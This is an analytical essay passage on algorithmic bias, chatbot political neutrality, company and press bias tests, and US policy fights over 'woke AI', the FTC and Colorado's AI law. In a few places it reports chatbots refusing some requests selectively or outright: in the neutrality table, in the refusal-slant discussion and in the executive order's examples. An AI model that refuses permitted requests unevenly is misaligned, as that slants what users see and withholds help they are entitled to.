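Lowry and Macpherson came close to this in 1988, when they wrote that the St George's program added no bias of its own, though they did not excuse the school. Sandra Mayson argues more generally that all prediction uses the past to guess the future, so any method of prediction in an unequal society will project past inequality forward. Replacing software with a judge's intuition would not help, because the judge predicts from the same past. Mayson does not conclude that predictions are neutral, but her argument is a good reason not to blame the software for everything.

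The claim that a model adds nothing is false in general. In the example of the firm that hired by address, the model and its cut-off left a wider gap between the groups than the old recruiters had.

The data are also an imperfect record, because people decide what to collect and with what instruments. Miller describes how early colour film captured many shades of light skin but made darker skin look flat. Laboratories calibrated their colours with a standard card that showed a white woman, so photographs of other people often failed to match their skin tone. Text collections are distorted too. Birhane gives the example of filters that remove pages containing listed words to keep out offensive material, but also remove text that LGBTQ+ people use to discuss sexual health.

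Designers also make choices that shape an algorithm's results, so it is not simply a mirror. Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center's *Review of “Algorithmic bias”* summarises an earlier article by Johnson, who argues that developers make value judgements when they choose an algorithm's goal, what counts as success and which data matter. Changing the target alone can make a large difference, as it did when Obermeyer and colleagues predicted illness instead of cost. The cut-off is also a choice, and so is how the score is used, since a high risk score can lead to punishment or to help.

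But suppose a lender makes all of these choices well. Its model predicts actual repayment and has good data on every group, yet the lender still refuses more people from poor areas because more of them would default. In this case the mirror argument is largely right about where the gap comes from, and a better model would not remove it. (Whether a model's unadjusted output should be called the accurate one is also disputed.) The lender still chooses what to do with the predictions, and it is responsible for that choice even though society is responsible for the gap.

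### LeCun and Gebru

This disagreement became a public quarrel in June 2020, after a program that sharpens photographs turned Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun blamed the program's training photographs, which were mainly of white people, and said the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, a co-author of *Gender Shades* who then co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied that she was tired of this framing and that many scholars had already explained what was wrong with it. "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias," she wrote.

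LeCun replied that he had been explaining one program and had never said that systems are biased only when their data is. He listed other sources of bias, including the choice of features, the model's structure, its training objective and the way people deploy it. Many readers thought he was lecturing an expert on her own subject. A few days later he wrote that he admired Gebru's work and was sorry that the way he had communicated had become the story.

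LeCun's list shows that he did not hold the mirror argument in its simple form. The two researchers were also partly talking about different things. He was explaining why a program's output was skewed, while she was talking about harm, which can occur without skew. Police could track people at a protest with a face recognition system that works equally well on everyone. Birhane describes a similar shift in research on face recognition, from measuring unequal accuracy to asking whether anyone should use the technology at all.

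Data may not fully explain even the Obama picture. Many different faces look identical when blurred enough, and the program had to search for one of them. The Verge reported that the artist Mario Klingemann used the same image generator, trained on the same photographs, with a different search method and got more non-white faces from the same blurred picture.

### Values in machine-learning research

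LeCun had also suggested during the exchange that bias should worry engineers who build products more than academic researchers, because a biased product does more damage than a biased paper. Abeba Birhane, Pratyusha Kalluri and colleagues examined academic research in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022). They read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, published in 2008–09 and 2018–19, and labelled the qualities that each paper's authors praised in their own work.

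"The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research" identified 59 values promoted in 100 highly cited machine learning papers. The most common included performance, efficiency, novelty and generalisation, which means that a method works on new examples. Only 15% of the papers connected their project to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harm. None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons.

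A defender of neutrality could reply that performance and efficiency are ordinary technical virtues, like strength in a bridge. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues argue that researchers tend to define these virtues in ways that favour powerful organisations. "Efficiency", for example, often means that a method can handle larger amounts of data, which helps those with the most data and computers. This is an interpretation, and a more efficient method can also help a small laboratory with a single machine. The counts are firmer evidence of what researchers considered worth mentioning. They cover papers from before 2020, when one of the two conferences began requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, so the share of papers that mention harm has probably risen since.

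### What each argument protects

Pitt's argument supports neutrality in aim only for the tool itself, because a program has no intentions, whatever its makers and users intend. The appeal to mathematics supports neutrality in procedure, since a formula gives the same output for the same input, although people still choose the formula. The mirror argument can support a developer's claim to neutrality in aim by tracing a gap to conditions the developer did not create. None of the three arguments shows that a system is neutral in effect, which can only be established by measurements of the kind described in earlier sections.

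## Whether a chatbot can be politically neutral

The studies of hiring, credit and adverts tested whether software treats groups of people alike. Critics often make a different complaint about chatbots such as ChatGPT, that they favour some political positions over others.

A system can treat demographic groups equally and still be politically one-sided. For example, a chatbot might argue for higher taxes on the wealthy whenever the subject comes up, and give the same answer to men and women, to Black and white users, and to rich and poor ones. A system can also discriminate without expressing a view on any policy, as a program does if it gives women's résumés lower scores because they are women's.

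The questions of algorithmic bias and political neutrality overlap when a political dispute is about fairness. Suppose a user asks whether universities should consider race in admissions, a form of affirmative action. Supporters think fairness requires it because applicants of different races have not had the same chances. Opponents think it is unfair because a university should judge each applicant without regard to race. A chatbot cannot stay out of this dispute by promising to be fair to every group, since the two sides disagree about what fairness means.

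### The argument that full neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. Their argument that no chatbot can fully achieve it runs roughly like this:

1. The political spectrum has no neutral point, because the moderate views between left and right are a political position too.
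2. Refusing to take a position also has effects, since inaction favours whichever side is already stronger.
3. Training a chatbot requires people to choose texts and rate answers, and their leanings can affect the result.
4. Therefore every chatbot favours some viewpoints over others.

They add that the ideal of neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone shares.

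The first premise is true of compromises. A chatbot that recommended giving preference to poor applicants instead of minority applicants would be backing a third policy, which has its own opponents. But a chatbot can describe the competing positions without recommending a compromise. It would still have to choose which positions to describe and how much space to give each, though that choice is less partisan.

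The second premise is also true, but the side that benefits varies. A chatbot that refuses to discuss admissions leaves the existing policy unchallenged, and race may be a factor under that policy in one country but not in another. The human choices cited in the third premise make some slant likely, but they don't establish how large it is or whether more training could reduce it.

The political philosopher John Rawls distinguished between neutrality of procedure, aim and effect. Dai and Xiao report that Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible, because a society's educational institutions inevitably make some outlooks more popular than others. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is in a similar position. Even always presenting two sides has an effect, since it can make a fringe view look more respectable.

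The philosopher Joseph Raz agreed that complete neutrality was unattainable but wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Fisher and colleagues start from this idea and recommend approximating neutrality instead of giving up on it.

Fisher and colleagues' argument is much weaker against neutrality of aim. A developer can sincerely try not to favour a side and still produce a slanted chatbot. Fisher and colleagues object that outsiders can never fully know a decision-maker's intentions, but this only makes a neutral aim hard to verify. They also concede that one form of neutrality may be possible for people who already accept values such as tolerance, which requires justifying political principles without claiming that one way of life is better than another.

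A chatbot can be neutral in its procedure, but only relative to a rule that someone has chosen. A developer might require it to treat mirrored requests alike, so that it will write a joke about a Democratic president if it will write one about a Republican. Anyone can check whether the chatbot follows this rule, but someone has to decide which requests mirror each other. Requests to argue for and against a tax cut probably do, while requests to argue for and against the safety of vaccines do not if the evidence strongly favours one side.

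### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

Fisher and colleagues describe eight approximations of neutrality. The first four apply to a single answer, the next three apply to a chatbot's behaviour as a whole, and the last applies to all the chatbots on the market. The table applies each to the question "Should universities consider race when they admit students?"

| Approach | What the user gets | Main drawback |
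|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I don't discuss political questions." | The user learns nothing |
| Avoidance | "The US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023." | Stating the current policy can look like endorsing it |
| Reasonable pluralism | The main arguments for and against, and some alternatives | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | An argument for one side, with a label stating its slant | The argument may persuade people despite the label |
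| Uniform neutrality | The same answer, whether the user lives in Texas or California | The shared answer may be slanted |
| Reflective neutrality | Support for the policy if the user favours it, and opposition if the user opposes it | It reinforces what people already think |
| System transparency | Whatever answer the chatbot normally gives, plus a published account of its biases | The biases remain |
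| Neutrality through diversity | One company's chatbot argues for the policy and another's argues against it | Few people may consult both |

No chatbot can follow all of these at once. Uniform neutrality forbids the tailoring that reflective neutrality requires. Companies may nonetheless combine parts of them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that the company would make the default ChatGPT as neutral as it could but that the solution was to let users personalise it, as Schaul (2026) reports in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*

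Refusal can also create the slant it is meant to avoid. If a chatbot agrees to argue for affirmative action but refuses to argue against it, it favours one side, even though each refusal looks cautious on its own. An auditor would have to compare many answers to notice the pattern.

### Tests by the companies

Many early tests gave chatbots political quizzes, such as the Political Compass, which places people on a left-right scale based on the statements they agree with. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* used such quizzes but called them imperfect, because they oversimplify people's beliefs and cannot capture how a chatbot behaves over a long conversation. A quiz's designers also decide where the centre lies. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond partisan leaning*, also object to tests that ask a model to play a character or sort its answers into predefined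 ideologies, because the framing may affect the results.

OpenAI tried to test something closer to ordinary use. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, each asked in five ways, from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. One of the company's own models, GPT-5 thinking, graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1. It looked for five faults:

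- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The older models GPT-4o and o3 had worst-case scores of 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged liberal questions reduced the objectivity of the answers more than charged conservative questions did.

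OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed any political bias. But most conversations are not about politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one answer in 1,000 were political, an overall rate of 0.01% could mean that a tenth of the political answers were biased. The company wrote the definition of bias, the questions and the reference answers, and used one of the models under test as the grader.

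Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, compares a model's answers to paired requests from opposing political sides. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives the results from 2025.

| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

A model can get a high score even if its individual answers are one-sided. If it wrote equally persuasive essays for and against a policy, it would be even-handed, but a user who asked for only one of them would see only one side. Anthropic measured separately how often models acknowledged opposing views, and the best, Claude Opus 4.1, did so 46% of the time.

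Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, so its model graded both itself and its competitors. As a check, the company had GPT-5 grade the answers to a sample of 250 prompts. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one was polite but did not do what the user had asked.

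### Independent tests

In June 2026 the Washington Post published a test by its reporter Schaul, who asked several models policy questions and checked whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, as The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time. Grok, which its owner Elon Musk promotes as "anti-woke", gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave one-sided left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers.

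The models had to answer in no more than 30 words, which left little room to present two sides. In *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a critic reran the test on two of the models and removed its restrictions one after another.

| Answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
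| No special instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No special instructions or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The "fringe" questions included whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. The Post counted opposing this as left-leaning, although most Republicans would probably oppose it too. The critic kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. One of the Post's instructions also called the answer an "essay", which may have prompted the models to argue for one side. The critic's evidence for this, however, is within the margin of error.

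Counting one-sided answers can also miss a slant, because a model might describe both sides every time and then always recommend the left-wing policy. The critic used two newer models to check for this. They classified 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers as leaning at least somewhat to the left overall, but only 10.5% as solidly left-wing. They classified 81.1% of Claude's answers as even-handed and 15.8% as centre-left. So the Post exaggerated how one-sided the models are in ordinary use, but GPT-5.5 still leaned left, mostly moderately. The two newer models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose products they were rating, though the critic checked samples of their scores by hand.

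Another approach is to ask the public. Researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford asked a nationally representative sample of 10,000 Americans whether models' answers were slanted. Respondents thought nearly all of the 24 models leaned left. Schaul reports that they also preferred neutral answers, even to answers that agreed with their own party.

This avoids relying on a company or a single reporter to define bias, but it measures how an answer looks to Americans. If many people are mistaken about a fact, an accurate answer may seem partisan to them. The study also used the same instructions as the Post, including the word "essay", though it allowed longer answers.

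The critic offers several possible explanations for the slant. Developers train models to rely on expert sources, which can lead to conclusions that Americans associate with the left on subjects such as climate change. Companies also sell the same model around the world, and issues such as public health care are less controversial in most rich countries than in the United States. The critic also cites a 2024 study in which training for truthfulness alone produced a modest left-leaning tendency. None of this shows how much each cause contributes.

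### The executive order on "woke AI"

The US government has made political neutrality a condition for selling it chatbots. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty.
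- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

The second principle mostly concerns intent, since it forbids intentional slant but does not limit effects. Vendors can also comply by disclosing their ideological judgements, which resembles Fisher and colleagues' system transparency. The order does not rank the two principles, although they can conflict when the best evidence supports one party's position.

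The order states that the government should hesitate to regulate private AI but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. It gives three examples. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in pictures. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for other races. A third generated an answer saying that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The first two are clear failures of accuracy and equal treatment, and people who support diversity policies could object to them too. Josh Gruenbaum, who led federal purchasing at the General Services Administration (GSA), told FedScoop in August 2025 that the agency wanted models free from ideological bias.

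Critics can reply that the order is itself partisan because diversity policy is the only example of dogma it names. Its definition of DEI includes the distortion of facts about race and sex, which few people would defend, but also the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. Researchers use and dispute those concepts, and treating them as dogma partly settles a question that a neutral chatbot would present as open. A defender could answer that an example does not limit the rule, and that the ban on partisan judgements applies equally to conservative ones. That is true of the wording, but vendors trying to work out what officials will look for have only one side's ideas as a guide.

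### From the order to contracts

In December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to apply the order. Its memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

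An agency may ask for more if its planned use calls for it, including the model's standing instructions for handling contested questions, a description of what the filters block, the results of the vendor's own bias tests, and details of any training done abroad or changes made to satisfy a foreign government. But it should avoid demanding model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

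The memo exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles there. It does not cover AI that a contractor happens to use for its own administration. Agencies do not have to apply the requirements to free open-source models but should check the models before use. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it. A procurement commentator in Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) welcomed the memo for giving buyers clear rules, but warned that much would depend on how agencies carried it out.

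Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. That month GSA, which buys for much of the government, published a draft contract clause that again named diversity, equity and inclusion as examples of dogma. The law firm Baker Botts warned in *GSA's new AI clause* that officials might treat a company's tests for demographic bias as prohibited ideology, even though some states increasingly require such tests.

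GSA's June draft dropped the reference to diversity policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). But it would have required contractors to ensure that a model followed the principles, whereas the March draft had required only commercial efforts to do so, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*. A coalition of contractors objected that companies supplying other developers' models cannot guarantee those models' neutrality, according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

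The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It no longer bans "partisan or ideological judgments" but requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and can suspend their use at any time. A day later, the Pentagon sent its buyers template wording for applying the order's two principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Pentagon components can adapt the templates but must still comply with the order.

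Will (2026) collected reactions to the GSA clause in *‘Hallelujah’*. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, said the changes showed how unworkable the original requirement had been, both technically and as a contract term. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter clause left less room for political misuse, but that officials could still interpret "objectivity" to suit an agenda. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing models for bias but objected that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people", a judgment the clause leaves to the government.

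## Whether correcting for group differences is fairness or ideology

The federal purchasing rules bind only companies that sell AI to the US government. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, proposed applying a similar idea to all AI products. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that a company may be deceiving consumers if it secretly steers a system's output towards an ideological goal. The FTC thinks laws against unequal results between groups could push companies to do this.

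The proposed statement carries out Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025. The order told the FTC to explain how federal law overrides state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models, and it singled out Colorado's AI law. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* points out that the statement came almost four months after the order's deadline. The commissioners approved the proposal 2–0 and took comments until 31 July. The FTC (2026) said the comments would help it write a final policy, but the Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August. A final version would tell companies how the FTC means to apply Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices, but it would create no new legal duty.

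### The case against correction

The FTC's argument can be set out in four steps:

1. AI companies have led users to expect the most accurate output their systems can give.
2. Changing the output to even out results between groups makes it less accurate.
3. A company that does this without telling users deceives them.
4. No state can require a company to break federal law, so a state law that demands such changes must give way.

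*FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, quotes the FTC's main example, in which a company trains a model to correct "historical injustices" in its answers to factual questions. Few people would defend a chatbot that added several women to the list when a user asked who signed the Declaration of Independence. Because the FTC is targeting deliberate steering, it exempts ordinary mistakes caused by the limits of the technology.

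There is only one correct list of a document's signatories, but people disagree about whether the same reasoning applies to scoring a job applicant or a borrower.

### What users expect

The FTC's evidence for the first step is mostly advertising. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the statement cites Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The statement also cites a Forbes column for the claim that more than 90% of users do no further fact-checking.

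Three advocacy groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), object that the FTC offers no survey of what users believe and no record of complaints. They add that Anthropic and xAI make different promises in the quotations, which suggests that customers already choose between systems with openly different aims.

*Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argues that people also expect companies to obey the law and not to discriminate against them. The privacy group cites a poll by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights in which 75% wanted companies that use AI for decisions about jobs, loans and housing to prove that it does not discriminate. The poll asked what people want the law to require rather than what they expect from a product today, and neither side has good evidence on those expectations.

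The user of hiring software is normally the employer, who wants good workers but can be sued if the tool discriminates. A tool that keeps the employer within the law may be doing what the employer expects, even if that makes its predictions slightly less accurate.

### When a correction makes the output more accurate

The second step treats the model's original output as the accurate one. Public Knowledge and its partners reply that "accuracy" has a clear meaning for software that diagnoses a disease, because doctors can confirm the diagnosis. They think the term is less clear for software that judges job applications and makes no sense for a language model as a whole. Developers cannot turn such a model into a useful assistant without making choices in post-training, so there is no untouched version to return to. This is a good objection to using "unaltered" output as a standard, but a false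 answer to a factual question is still an error, and the groups accept that individual factual claims can be right or wrong.

A scoring model's accuracy depends on its target variable. The FTC itself refers to output that achieves "users' stated objectives". By that standard, correcting the health software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied made it more accurate. The software had predicted cost when the hospital wanted to find its sickest patients, though nobody had deliberately steered it away from that goal.

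An invented example shows how a correction can look like an error. A firm employs 100 people from each of two groups, and 50 in each group do the job well. Supervisors give good ratings to all 50 good workers in group A but to only 30 in group B. A model that predicts these ratings perfectly would recommend 50 people from A and 30 from B, overlooking 20 good workers. Another model, trained on a reliable record of the work itself, recommends all 100 good workers, but anyone who checked it against the ratings would count 20 mistakes.

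When the target is biased, the firm needs a better target, and equalizing selection rates is a poor substitute. Suppose the firm kept the first model and added 20 people from group B, picked at random from the 70 it had passed over. About 6 of them would be good workers and 14 would not. The firm would still overlook 14 good workers and would now also recommend 14 bad ones, so its mistakes would rise from 20 to 28.

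The second step is false as a general rule, because a correction can also leave accuracy unchanged. The two lending models compared earlier made the same number of mistakes, but one had a higher impact ratio, so a lender could choose it without losing accuracy. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center says the FTC's position contradicts more than a decade of research.

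### When a correction costs accuracy

Narrowing a hiring gap between groups sometimes means taking people who are less likely to be suitable. Suppose an employer has 600 places and 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. A model gives each applicant either a 70% or a 30% chance of being suitable, and these chances are correct for both groups. The higher chance goes to 400 applicants in group A and 200 in group B. With one cut-off for everyone, the employer takes all 600 of them. To narrow the gap, it has to reject some group A applicants with a 70% chance and take group B applicants with a 30% chance instead.

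| | One cut-off | Four-fifths rule met | Equal selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected from group A | 400 | 333 | 300 |
| Selected from group B | 200 | 267 | 300 |
| Impact ratio | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Suitable people among the 600 | 420 | 393 | 380 |

With equal rates, the employer would hire 40 fewer suitable workers, almost a tenth of the total. It would also reject people in group A while accepting people in group B who are less than half as likely to be suitable.

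The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans US employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, because of race or sex. But a developer could get much the same result by training a model with a heavy penalty for unequal selection rates. If the groups' base rates really differ, the penalty will make an accurate model less accurate. In that case, the FTC's concern about what a developer might do under legal pressure is reasonable. The language models that favour Black or female names may have been overcorrected, though nobody has shown that their training caused the preference.

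It is hard for a company to know which situation it is in. Unlike the employer in the table, it doesn't know each applicant's true chances. It has only its records, and a gap in those records could reflect a difference in suitability, biased ratings or both.

### Disclosure and state law

The third step is more persuasive. If a vendor says its tool picks the best candidates but has designed it to pass over some of them, the vendor has misled the employer, whatever one thinks of the motive. The same principle would apply to a vendor that called its tool unbiased without having tested it.

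In the FTC's view, companies can avoid liability by telling users what the system aims to do. The notice would have to be prominent, and a line in the terms of service might not be enough. Arnold & Porter point out that companies don't know whether it would be enough to state that their systems are designed to comply with anti-discrimination law.

Public Knowledge and its partners object that the FTC would be forcing companies to announce that they had put ideology above accuracy, even though many companies would deny it. They compare this to an agency ordering a newspaper to print a warning about its slant. They would accept a duty to disclose facts, such as the sources of a model's training data or its developer's standing instructions. For a hiring tool, the vendor could publish the impact ratio before and after any correction, and the change in accuracy. An employer would learn more from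 those three figures than from a statement about ideology.

Criticism also came from groups that usually favour light regulation. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned against letting the FTC become "the arbiter of truth". The International Center for Law & Economics called the discussion of state law too vague to be useful and doubted that state AI laws necessarily frustrate the purposes of the FTC Act.

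Federal law displaces a state law if a company cannot obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress wanted. Public Knowledge and its partners say the FTC has not identified any state law that requires deception. A company could satisfy both a state and the FTC by correcting its model and telling users it had done so. The FTC could answer that such changes are hard to explain fully, so state laws make hidden changes more likely. No court has yet tested the theory that federal law displaces these state laws, according to PPC Land.

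### Does avoiding disparate impact require discrimination?

Another objection to correcting for group differences is that it treats people according to race, even when the correction is fully disclosed and doesn't reduce accuracy. In the *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*, the FTC makes this objection and announces that it will no longer bring disparate-impact claims. It argues that the only reliable protection against such claims is to balance the numbers by race, and that a law meant to prevent discrimination therefore ends up requiring it.

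Justice Antonin Scalia had made the argument in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case about firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. The city had thrown out the results of a promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. Scalia wrote that disparate-impact law puts "a racial thumb on the scales" by making employers base decisions on racial outcomes. If the government may not discriminate by race, he reasoned, it may not order employers to do so either.

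The FTC adds that almost any requirement produces gaps between groups, and that these gaps often have innocent causes. It quotes the law professor Gail Heriot, who promised $10,000 to the favourite charity of anyone who could name a job qualification, taken from a real case, that affected every group equally, and who says she has not had to pay.

Heriot is probably right about small differences, but the law allows differences that the job justifies, and officials normally look for much larger gaps. Researchers found no adverse impact on Black applicants in most of the pymetrics positions they tested, although the models never received anyone's race.

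The FTC also criticises the use of surnames and addresses to estimate race when it isn't recorded. The method makes errors, but those errors can also hide a gap between groups, as ZIP codes did in the credit data that Bakker and colleagues analysed.

The FTC argues that disparate-treatment claims are sufficient because judges are good at seeing through excuses for intentional discrimination. This assumes that someone intended to discriminate. Nobody at Amazon decided to penalise the word "women's", and Judge Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination against Workday because the plaintiff had no facts pointing to intent. Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* defends disparate-impact claims as a way to investigate discrimination caused by AI tools. Disparate-impact claims may be the only ones available when a model has learned a penalty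 by itself.

### Choosing among race-blind models

A developer can often narrow a gap between racial groups without giving anyone points for their race. The developer compares models that don't use race as an input and chooses a less discriminatory alternative. That model applies the same formula to every applicant, and changing the race on someone's file would not change their result.

Scalia's objection still has some force here, because the developer chose the model partly for its racial results. Some people who would have passed under a different model will fail. In the earlier lending example, the model with the smaller gap refused an additional 40 reliable borrowers from group B.

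But none of those borrowers had a right to be judged by the other model. The New Haven firefighters had studied for and passed an exam, then lost the benefit because of the racial make-up of the results. The majority in *Ricci* ruled for them, but also said that federal employment law lets an employer consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. Choosing a model before anyone applies looks more like designing a test than discarding its results, which makes it the most defensible form of correction under existing case law. The Supreme Court has not decided whether disparate-impact law is constitutional, a question Scalia expected it to face "sooner or later".

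### xAI's lawsuit against Colorado

Colorado's AI law brought these arguments to court. The original act, Senate Bill 24-205 (2024), required companies that develop or use AI for important decisions, such as those about jobs and loans, to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". That term covered disparate impact as well as disparate treatment. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law But the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), criticism from industry and a failed attempt at compromise led the legislature to postpone the act from February to June 2026.

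On 9 April 2026 xAI, the developer of Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser. It argued, among other things, that the act compelled speech because xAI would have to change what Grok produces to fit the state's idea of fairness. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April, arguing that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making developers discriminate. The act's definition of algorithmic discrimination helps this argument, because it exempted the use of AI to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination and so did not treat all uses of race alike.

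The speech argument is stronger for some systems than for others. In its comment to the FTC, the ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, points out that some uses of AI models count as speech or editorial activity and others do not. A chatbot's essay on affirmative action resembles a newspaper column, but a credit score that leads to a refusal is part of a business decision, and the law has regulated discrimination in such decisions for decades.

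The free speech argument also applies to the federal government, and Public Knowledge and its partners use it to oppose the FTC's proposal. If Colorado may not require xAI to produce more equal results, it is hard to see why the FTC may require it to produce more accurate ones.

The court never examined how the original act worked in practice. On 27 April it ordered Weiser not to enforce the act, or any legislation amending it, until the state had finished writing its rules and the court had ruled on the constitutional challenge. The legislature then repealed the act and replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189. LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) dates the change to 14 May.

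Colorado's new law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires companies to disclose their use of automated decision-making and gives consumers certain rights over those decisions. Tech Policy Press reports that the law uses existing federal and state civil rights laws as its standard for bias. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The FTC acknowledges that Colorado "materially revised" its law but says many of the same concerns remain, because an AI company could still be liable when a customer's use of its product has discriminatory results.

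The lawsuit continued after the repeal. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that enforcement was still suspended and that the attorney general would hold a hearing on the new rules on the 26th. Colorado's law may therefore take effect in January before anyone can enforce it. Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold* reports that Griswold, now Colorado's secretary of state, won the November election for attorney general, so she will take over both the law and the case.

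### Where disparate-impact claims survive

Under a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule in effect since 21 July 2026, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate treatment but not disparate impact. Opponents have challenged the rule in court. The FTC shares the bureau's reading of the act.

Other laws still allow such claims.

| Law | What it covers | Basis for disparate-impact claims |
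|---|---|---|
| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Jobs; race, sex, religion and national origin | Congress wrote them into the law in 1991 |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Jobs; people aged 40 or over | Supreme Court ruling, 2005 |
| Fair Housing Act | Homes, including mortgages | Supreme Court ruling, 2015 |
| Some state laws | Varies | State legislation and court rulings |

A mortgage lender can therefore still face a federal claim over a model that refuses more Black applicants, but the new rule bars such a claim over a car loan. Massachusetts's attorney general could pursue Earnest over student loans because state law does not depend on the federal credit act.

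Any remaining federal cases will come mostly from private plaintiffs, because an executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The FTC cites a Justice Department opinion on Title VII, issued on 9 June 2026, for the view that the federal government may not coerce employers into decisions "motivated by race". Such opinions guide federal agencies but do not bind the courts, so they would not stop a case like Mobley's.

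### The European Union's approach

In EU employment law, by contrast, a neutral rule that disadvantages a group defined by race, sex, religion, disability, age or sexual orientation is unlawful indirect discrimination unless the employer can justify it. The complaint against Meta's job adverts in the Netherlands succeeded on this basis without proof that anyone had intended to exclude women. EU law also limits corrections for group differences. Setting a lower cut-off for one race would normally be direct discrimination, with only narrow exceptions for positive action.

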